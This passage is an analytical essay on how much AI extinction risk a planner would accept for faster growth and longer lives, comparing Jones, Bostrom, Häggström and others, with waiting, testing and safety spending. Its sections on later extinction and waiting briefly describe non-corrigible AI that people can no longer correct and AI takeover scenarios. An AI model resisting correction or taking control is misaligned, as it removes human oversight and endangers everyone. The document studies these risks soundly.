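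In the model with γ = 2, the AI researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk, 16.2 percent, is too high to accept even for infinite consumption, but it is just over half the risk worth taking for 10 percent growth and a halved death rate.

### Patience and population

Caring more about the future lowers the cutoff towards zero when AI affects only consumption, but raises it when AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate before mortality, which is impatience minus the birth rate, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. Adding mortality gives an effective rate of 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it.

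| Singularity with less discounting | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| γ = 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

If AI halves mortality, people live far more years than they would without it. A constant stream of utility is worth 11 times as much when discounted at 0.05 percent as at 0.55 percent, which accounts for a cutoff of about 91 percent.

Much of that figure comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. If only existing people counted and they were not impatient, their effective discount rate would equal their death rate. Halving the death rate would then give a cutoff of about 50 percent at constant consumption.

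Jones considers this problem and offers a second example, with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed number of years. Doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. But the result depends on the population growing. If births halved when lifespans doubled, the population and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who cared only about that total would accept no extinction risk for longer lives. Longevity is therefore valuable in these models either because it benefits particular people who would otherwise die, or because it increases the population.

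### Bostrom's launch-or-never model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the benefit to people alive today. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so going without AI is not safe for anyone. He thinks the choice is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

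Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, or around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

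(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any extinction risk below 97 percent.

Life after AI might also be better, so Bostrom allows a year of it to be worth more than a year of life now. He repeats the calculation for a medical advance that adds only 20 years.

| Value of a year after AI (present = 1) | 1,400 years to live | 60 years to live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 66.7% |
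| 10 | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The quality of life hardly matters in the first column but matters a great deal in the second. With γ = 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption, even unlimited consumption could make a year of life only one sixth better, which would raise the cutoff from 33.3 percent to 43 percent. Doubling the quality of life would require something else, such as better health or new kinds of goods.

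### Discounting and the value of later years

The 97 percent figure is based on valuing the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in two ways. The first is to discount future years for pure impatience. At a death rate m and a discount rate ρ, a person's expected remaining years are worth 1/(m + ρ) present years. With 3 percent discounting, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years is worth less than 33.

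The second is to let additional years add less and less to the value of a life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that they value a doubled life at less than twice as much. Health economists have estimated how quickly the value of additional years falls, and Bostrom uses their results to value a life of x discounted years at x^0.74 in his main case. Doubling x then multiplies the value of the life by 1.67. The table applies these assumptions to the choice between launching now and never, with the quality of life unchanged.

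| Yearly discount rate | All years count equally | Later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% |

Discounting has by far the larger effect. Bostrom's more elaborate models also include the option of waiting while AI becomes safer, and under many settings a short delay is best.

Some people would go further than either adjustment. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer is no great benefit. The value of a whole life would then have an upper bound, and the share-of-the-bound formula would apply to lifespan as it does to consumption, so even the prospect of an endless life could justify only a limited risk.

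Bostrom rejects this view because old age now brings illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which AI medicine is supposed to prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that a healthy person of 900 would value another century as much as a healthy person of 30 does.

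### The heavy tail of lifespan

The figure of 1,400 years is a guess about a very uncertain quantity. Because life expectancy is one divided by the hazard rate, small changes in a very low hazard change life expectancy greatly. Reducing a yearly hazard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 9,000 years, and a further cut to 1 in 100,000 adds 90,000.

Suppose someone thinks that, if AI succeeds, the yearly hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1 percent. Life expectancy exceeds L years when the hazard is below 1/L, so for L above 1,000,

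P(life expectancy > L) = 1,000/L.

This is a power law with α = 1, like the prizes in the St Petersburg game. The median is 2,000 years, but the mean is infinite. More generally, if f(h) is the probability density of the hazard h, average life expectancy is

∫ f(h)/h dh,

which is infinite whenever the density stays above some positive number as h approaches zero. The belief about the hazard can have the thinnest of tails, and even a strict upper limit, and still produce a heavy upper tail for lifespan.

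The mean is finite if the density falls to zero fast enough as h approaches zero. If it falls in proportion to h in the same range, average life expectancy is 2,000 years. The mean is also finite if the hazard has a lower limit, and accidents, wars and the eventual death of stars all suggest that it does. Bostrom mentions that minds might be copied into computers and backed up, which would remove many but not all causes of death.

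If mean life expectancy were infinite and future years counted in full, any extinction risk short of certainty would be acceptable, even with a ceiling on the utility of each year. But average life expectancy rises slowly as the minimum annual risk of death falls. If that risk is spread evenly down to a minimum of one in a million, the average is about 6,900 years, and with a minimum of one in a billion it is about 13,800. To justify an extinction risk of 99.9 percent, the average would have to reach 40,000 years, which requires annual risks of death as low as about 4 × 10⁻²¹. No physical process that people depend on is known to be anywhere near that reliable.

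Discounting future years of life removes the tail almost completely. At 3 percent, an endless life is worth only 33.3 present years and would raise Bostrom's cutoff from 44.2 to 45.5 percent. Valuing a life expectancy of x years at x^0.74 also makes the average finite when α is 1. The very high cutoffs come mainly from extending life from decades to centuries, and the number of centuries matters little.

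Bostrom notes that if more exotic possibilities are allowed, expected lifespan may be infinite both with and without superintelligence. Even a small chance that ordinary medicine eventually abolishes death would make it infinite without superintelligence. The two expected lifespans could not then be compared by subtraction, and an infinite expected lifespan with AI would not be a reason to accept the risk.

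### A threshold or a recommendation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to how Bostrom presents these results. Bostrom can answer critics by saying he merely worked out what one moral view implies, but Häggström thinks readers will take the paper as a case for rushing ahead. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work.

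In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to several similar complaints. He wrote that the simple model does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, only that developing superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He included the model because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. He said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it deserved study as one part of a more plausible position. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly to support faster development, he agreed that this was plausible.

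The paper supports both readings. It states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy depends on ignoring future people. The mathematics is correct given its assumptions, but a politician who read only the abstract could easily miss how much those assumptions exclude.

### Counting future people

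The cutoff falls quickly once future generations count. Suppose that humanity's survival would bring F years of life to future people for each person alive today, with or without AI, and that longer lives do not reduce the number of births. Launching is then better if

δ < (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + F).

If the population stays at its present size, F is roughly the number of years that humanity would otherwise last.

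| Future years per person alive today (F) | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% |

A person who expects humanity to last 10,000 years and counts all those lives equally would therefore accept about an eighth of the risk that Bostrom's model allows. The result also changes if people are less impartial. One reader assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, recalculated Bostrom's delays, and found that an immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of his scenarios.

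AI might also help future generations by protecting humanity from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. If it doubled F from 10,000 to 20,000 years, the cutoff would rise from 12 to 53 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts that a lower extinction risk from other causes would favour AI in its model, but argues that the extinction risk from AI appears several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk AI could remove. The paper treats this case as equivalent to Jones's, but its reply is weaker against ordinary deaths, because disease, accidents and old age kill almost 1 percent of the population every year, while asteroids and supervolcanoes very rarely threaten humanity.

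How much people care about distant generations is disputed. In the online discussion, Bostrom's defenders pointed to falling birth rates and low government spending on the distant future as signs that people care little. His critics answered that countries plan for climate change and nuclear waste over many decades, and that almost any politician would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end. Both observations can be true. People may give future generations much less weight than themselves, but so many future years are at stake that even a small weight can lower the cutoff a great deal. At a weight of 1 percent, a future of a million years counts as 10,000 years, and the cutoff is 12 percent.

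### Dying together and dying separately

Bostrom's model, like Jones's, treats a given probability that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of that share of the population. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the extinction risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies at launch.

One reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost anyone would find the plan monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the plan's survivors could have children and rebuild.

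Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers are the same. He added that such a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which many people dislike even if everyone had the same chance. Both are reasons to judge the second plan worse than we would from life expectancy alone. They do not make the first plan better, and they do not answer the argument that extinction destroys more than the lives of those who die.

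Ordinary deaths also differ from extinction in what survives them. People who die at different times leave behind children, friends, and unfinished work and institutions that others carry on, and many find some consolation in that. Extinction would end all of this, and medicine would not make up for the loss even if it added as many years of life as extinction would take. Counting years of life therefore compares the two only in terms of what the people who die lose.

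The models also omit futures in which AI leaves people alive but miserable. Some readers feared that whoever controlled AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Longer lives would improve the good outcome but also worsen this one. If the bad outcome were 1,400 years of life as much worse than death as present life is better than it, the cutoff would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. Bostrom points out, however, that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction, though only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

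### What people want, and who decides

Häggström also argues that the calculation ignores what people want. Suppose someone asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström expects that the person would find the question absurd and refuse to name any probability. That answer might reflect disbelief more than a considered preference, since most people have never had reason to think about living so long. Even so, a planner who replaced people's stated wishes with a formula would be deciding for them what is in their interest.

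Many people would give up years of their own lives for their children. Bostrom replies that concern for family can be a reason either to delay AI or to hurry it. Grandparents may want to delay it for the sake of their grandchildren, who have long lives ahead of them anyway, while younger people may want to hurry it for the sake of parents who are close to death. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström observes that this leaves out concern for generations not yet born.

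The surgical analogy is weakest on consent. A patient chooses their own operation and risks only their own life. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI instead to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and the two relatives beside them. The example understates the benefits of AI, which could be more like saving a dying passenger's life. But it shows that the driver needs the passengers' permission even if the benefits outweigh the risk. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He does not ask for unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

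Answering a related criticism, Bostrom said that analysing the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it, and that the people and institutions who do decide will probably lack full legitimacy. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not a reason to act on it without asking people. Refusing to develop AI also affects people who did not agree to that choice. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 5 years left would gain life expectancy as long as the risk of dying from AI was below 80 percent. For a person with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25 percent. The result of a majority vote would therefore depend on the voters' ages. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour the old, the sick and the poor, who should generally want AI sooner.

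The average also does not show who would receive the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and everyone else's prospects stayed the same, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, while everybody would still bear the extinction risk.

### Cures without superintelligence

In his model, Bostrom attributes the entire difference between 40 and 1,400 years of life to superintelligence. Several readers objected that biologists, perhaps using weaker and safer AI, might extend lives without it. Bostrom considers what would happen if mortality fell before superintelligence was launched, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

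| Without superintelligence | With superintelligence | Discount rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1,400 years | 0 | 97% |
| 80 years | 1,400 years | 0 | 94% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 80 years | 1,400 years | 3% | 28% |
| 40 years | 60 years | 0 | 33% |
| 50 years | 60 years | 0 | 17% |

The objection makes little difference if superintelligence would add many centuries of life and people don't discount them. It matters much more with ordinary discounting, or if superintelligence would improve only modestly on what medicine could do anyway.

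Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait, and that AI short of superintelligence might contribute to it. But he observes that progress has been slow so far and doubts that weaker AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. That argument partly applies to superintelligence too. A superintelligence could find promising treatments sooner and design better trials, but showing that a treatment keeps people alive for decades takes time unless an earlier measurement can reliably stand in for survival.

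### Medicine and lifespan in 2026

AI's medical successes up to 2026 are mostly in the early stages of treatment. Jones lists protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. Like AI's success at diagnosis, these are reasons to expect better medicine but only weak evidence about lifespan. No one can yet tell whether tools that have been in use for a year or two will add decades to people's lives.

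The way people age also makes large gains harder than Jones's model suggests. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give a person of 50 the risk now faced by a person of 42, and add only about eight years to life expectancy. A cure for a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add a little over three years. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, because he assumes that the rate is the same at every age.

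This lowers the cutoff considerably. Suppose a person has exactly 40 years left, a discount rate of 1 percent and γ = 2, and values a year of life at six years of consumption. If AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate at every age, adding eight years of life, the cutoff is about 20 percent, compared with 29 percent in Jones's model. Longer lives still account for most of the cutoff, since growth alone would give 6.5 percent.

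Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that medicine can keep a person's yearly risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's for centuries. At 90, that risk is now a few hundred times as high as at 20, and preventing the rise would require something different from curing diseases one by one. Nothing known about biology rules this out, but success at diagnosis and drug discovery is weak evidence of how soon, if ever, AI could do it.

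## Irreversibility, waiting and paying for safety

The cutoffs for consumption and for longer lives come from comparing launching advanced AI now with never launching it, but society can also wait. If it launches later and succeeds, it still gets most of the benefits, whereas if it launches now and dies out, it loses all of them and any chance to try again.

Jones's growth model shows how unequal these losses can be. Suppose γ is 2, a life-year is worth six years of consumption, and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. A safe launch today gives welfare of 341.7, and a safe launch in ten years gives 336.2. The delay lowers welfare by 1.6 percent, while extinction eliminates all of it. Faster growth is worth much more with logarithmic utility, but the delay still lowers welfare by only 6.6 percent.

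### Why a larger upside is not a reason to hurry

Let G be welfare if AI succeeds and N welfare without AI. If the alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − N/G, which approaches 100 percent as G grows. The choice between two dates is different. Suppose that waiting preserves a share s of the value of success and lowers the extinction risk from δ₀ to δ₁. Leaving aside the value of the waiting period itself, waiting is better if

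s × (1 − δ₁) × G > (1 − δ₀) × G.

G cancels out because a larger upside increases the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion. If s is 99 percent and the risk today is 10 percent, waiting is better as long as the risk falls below 9.1 percent, whether success would be worth ten times as much as ordinary life or a billion times as much.

A heavy upper tail is a strong reason to launch AI eventually, but not by itself a reason to launch it soon. If the upside is infinite, launching now and launching later both have infinite expected value, so expected value cannot rank them. A rule that compares the chances of success instead favours whichever date has the better chance.

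In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom made a related argument that someone who counts future people equally should care far more about whether humanity builds an advanced civilisation that supports vast numbers of happy lives than about when. Each year of delay wastes an enormous amount of possible welfare, because stars are burning fuel that such a civilisation could use. But the stars will last for billions of years, and extinction would waste all of that time. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

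### What a delay loses

If AI is delayed, people who die in the meantime never get its benefits, and on a person-affecting view, gains to people born later cannot make up for that. At 170,000 deaths a day, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay.

Other dangers continue during a delay. If pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out over ten years. At 1 percent a year, the chance is 9.5 percent. Bostrom expects the world to become more dangerous, if anything, as AI approaches superintelligence, because weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a war.

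A delay might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water each time. It could happen even without indecision if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

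Suppose that launching now carries a 10 percent extinction risk, and that waiting would eliminate the risk but might turn into a permanent refusal to launch. If life without AI is worth half as much as success, waiting is better if the chance of permanent refusal is below 20 percent. If life without AI is worth only a hundredth as much, that chance must be below 10.1 percent. The more valuable success is relative to life without AI, the closer permanent refusal comes to being as bad as extinction, although later generations could still reverse a refusal.

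### Launching now or in ten years

A fuller comparison includes the value of the waiting period. Let w be that value, as a fraction of the value of a successful launch today. Waiting is better if w + s(1 − δ₁) is greater than 1 − δ₀, which means that the later risk must satisfy

δ₁ < 1 − (1 − δ₀ − w)/s.

The table applies this to a ten-year delay under three sets of assumptions. The first two count only people alive today and assume, as Bostrom does, that success would give each survivor 1,400 years of life.

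| Risk if launched now | Risk needed in ten years: constant 2.5% death rate | Risk needed: actual death rates | Risk needed: counting all future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not worth waiting | not worth waiting | 4.0% |
| 10% | not worth waiting | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 20% | not worth waiting | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 36.6% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

Bostrom's constant death rate gives people a realistic average of 40 more years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. At 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Over ten years, 22 percent of people would die at his rate, compared with roughly 8 percent in reality. This difference matters a great deal at moderate levels of risk. At his rate, a 20 percent extinction risk is too low to justify a ten-year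 wait, even if waiting would eliminate it. At actual death rates, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 13.8 percent.

The last column assumes that humanity could last a million years and faces a 0.1 percent yearly extinction risk from other causes. Ten years of waiting is then a negligible part of the future, so the risk from AI has to fall by only about one percentage point or less, enough to offset the other dangers.

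### The best length of delay

Bostrom also asks how long society should wait if safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate. Each extra year of waiting means that some people die before the launch, but it also makes the launch safer for everyone else. The two effects balance when the extinction risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which the extinction risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 0.07 percent. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, society should launch when the risk is down to 18.6 percent. The next table gives the best delay in years according to his formula.

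| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but real. The best delay is shorter if progress is fast, because most of the danger is soon gone, or if progress is extremely slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

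He assumes a constant death rate, which makes these delays too short. As today's population ages, its yearly death rate should reach roughly 0.9 percent in ten years. With that rate and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, society should launch when the risk reaches about 7 percent instead of 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait would be nine or ten years instead of eight months.

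Counting future people changes the answer even more, because the relevant rate is then the extinction risk from other causes rather than the rate at which individuals die. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and AI would remove it, then by the same reasoning it is best to launch when the risk from AI is down to 0.94 percent. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent, this takes 29 years.

Impatience can favor a longer or a shorter wait. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens Bostrom's eight-month wait to 2.6 years, because the distant years that AI would add to people's lives count for less. But if AI would also make life much better, impatient people want that better life to begin sooner.

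Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it could fail, and use it to help with the research. The easiest improvements come first, so the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. In several scenarios, society should hurry to reach that stage. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed speed-up in safety research and on developers being willing to pause just when the system has become most valuable to them.

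### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it does not make AI safer, because society may learn in the meantime whether AI is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology while it learns about the harm it might do. They show that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. They also find that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage increases with the technology's productivity.

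Suppose AI is either safe or certain to kill everyone, and ten years of research would show which. In the growth model above, waiting lowers welfare by 5.5 units if AI is safe. If AI is deadly, waiting preserves the 325 units that people would have without AI. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that AI is deadly exceeds 1.7 percent.

The result is very different if AI offers existing people 1,400 years of life. At actual death rates, a ten-year wait shortens the average person's expected life by about 102 years if AI is safe and lengthens it by only 40 if AI is deadly. Waiting just to find out whether AI is deadly is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is exceeds 72 percent. But if researchers could also repair a dangerous AI within those ten years, waiting would preserve the 1,400 years as well, and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent. Most of the value of waiting in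 this case comes from being able to repair a dangerous AI.

Real tests would be less informative. In Bostrom's version, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing extinction. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so it is hard to distinguish them with only a few tests. Tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems. Testing still improves the expected outcome, but only if the people in charge are prepared to act on a bad result, because the benefit comes from launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones.

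### Extinction that comes later

A launch that goes well at first can still end in extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI that starts with good goals but is not corrigible, meaning that people can no longer correct it when circumstances change or its goals turn out to be flawed. It might, for example, keep producing a pollutant that nobody initially knew was dangerous.

Growiec and Prettner ask how far away certain extinction would have to be for a planner to accept it in exchange for rapid growth. The table gives the earliest extinction date the planner would accept, in years after an AI takeover, if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent.

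| γ | 3% discount rate | 1% discount rate | 0.2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 85 | 267 |
| 1.5 | 196 | 613 | 3,567 |
| 2 | 379 | 1,186 | 6,551 |

In the main case, with γ = 1.5 and 3 percent discounting, the planner accepts certain extinction in exchange for faster growth only if it is at least 196 years away. This cutoff is closely related to the 0.28 percent cutoff for the risk of immediate extinction in the same case, because both involve giving up about the same share of welfare. Utility is so close to its ceiling that welfare is almost a constant stream, and at a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28 percent of that stream's present value.

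Like the cutoff, the date therefore depends on the zero point of utility. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner accepts certain extinction after only 63 years, when many of today's children would still be alive. The horizon is this short mainly because of discounting. At 3 percent, a year of life 63 years from now gets about 15 percent of the weight of a year today. Anyone who rejects that weighting should also reject the 63-year figure and has reason to doubt the 196-year figure.

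The danger could also grow gradually. In another of the paper's scenarios, the hazard rate of extinction is ε × ln C, where C is consumption and ε sets how strongly growth adds to the danger. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt. Adding up the hazard over time gives the chance of surviving to year t:

exp(−½εgt²).

Expected survival time is the area under this curve, √(π/(2εg)). With ε = 0.001, it is about 72 years if growth is 30 percent a year and 280 years if growth is 2 percent. Growing 15 times as fast cuts expected survival time by almost three quarters.

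These figures start from bare subsistence, where C = 1. Present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence on the scale that reproduces the paper's other results. If we start from that level, the hazard is 1.1 percent in the first year, and expected survival with 30 percent growth falls to about 47 years. With γ of 1.5 or 2, the planner would refuse AI unless ε were almost exactly zero.

That is partly because the hazard never stops rising. The paper also includes a version in which the hazard levels off. With γ = 1.5, 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting, the planner tolerates a long-run hazard of up to 0.009 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 1.7 percent. The limit again depends heavily on the zero point. At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a constant hazard of up to 0.54 percent a year if a life-year is worth six years of consumption.

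Both versions assume that the AI does nothing to reduce the danger. A society still in control might spend more on safety as it grew richer, because people would value their lives more and could afford more protection. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend much on reducing them. They suggest that faster growth could be safer overall if it shortens this period. This requires that people, or an AI acting for them, can still spend the new wealth on safety.

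### What safety is worth

Spending on safety reduces the probability of the worst outcome without giving up the best one, so a large upside makes safety more valuable. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years to each person, compared with less than five months if they have only 40 years to lose.

*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, even if utility has no ceiling. The paper assumes a very high value of life, which exaggerates the amount when γ is above 1, but the planner would still pay a great deal under Jones's more realistic calibration. The table shows the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction, assuming a life-year is worth six years of consumption and the effective discount rate is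 2 percent.

| γ | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 36% |

People would give up a larger share if they expected rapid growth, because they would soon be rich enough to miss it less. But these shares are the most they would pay to remove the risk entirely. How much they should spend also depends on how much that spending reduces the risk.

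### Jones's estimate of safety spending

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 5 percent of output a year.

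His model also accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. Society spends part of its income on safety for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. In the main case, the extinction risk is 1 percent if society spends nothing. Spending a whole year's output would lower it to 0.75 percent, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5 percent. The best level of spending is the point at which the safety gained from one more dollar is worth as much as the consumption given up.

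Jones calculates that it is optimal to spend 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent. Spending nothing is optimal in about a third of the simulations, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, while spending at least 1 percent of output is optimal in 65 percent. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

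The main result conflicts with the value of life the model assumes. Jones puts annual consumption at $56,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of that for ten years comes to about $88,000. The resulting cut in the risk of death, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Society would be paying about $27 million for each life it expected to save.

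The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years' income, so it values each life ten times too highly. With the same unit for both, his result for a 1 percent risk applies to a 10 percent risk instead.

| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's result | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of output | 0 |
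| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

With consistent units and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The inconsistent units also make the simulation averages too high. Correcting the units weakens the claim that even a selfish society facing a 1 percent risk should spend heavily, but the case remains strong at the 5 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave. Some concern for future people restores the case at 1 percent. If society cares, in the way Jones models, about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending is about 4.9 percent of output.

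A simpler test does not require the model. Spending 1 percent of US output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is less than a fiftieth of a 5 percent risk. Nobody has measured how much this spending would lower the risk, and the first billion dollars would probably achieve more than the hundredth. The test also understates the value of the spending because it counts only American lives, while extinction would kill everyone else too.

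Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They think this is a better basis for policy than the welfare of distant generations, because democratic governments could not follow a principle that would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today. Their argument holds for AI if the risk is at least a few percent and money can reduce it. If the risk is much smaller, the case for spending depends on the welfare of future people.

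### Anthropic's training delay

The AI company Anthropic is an example of a developer choosing to wait. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

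The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks much more is needed. In its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but seriously disagrees with parts of it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination would probably be necessary.

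If superintelligence arrived a full six weeks later, about 7 million more people would die before it came, slightly fewer than one in 1,000 of the world's population. On Bostrom's assumptions about longevity, the delay would still benefit people alive today if it lowered the extinction risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Six weeks of better security and alignment work could plausibly achieve that, though no one can measure a change that small. The transferred employees may matter more than the lost time, because they could speed up safety research long after training resumes.

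Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put such waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, superintelligence arrives 37 days later if all companies wait 14 days, and 126 days later if they wait 60 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

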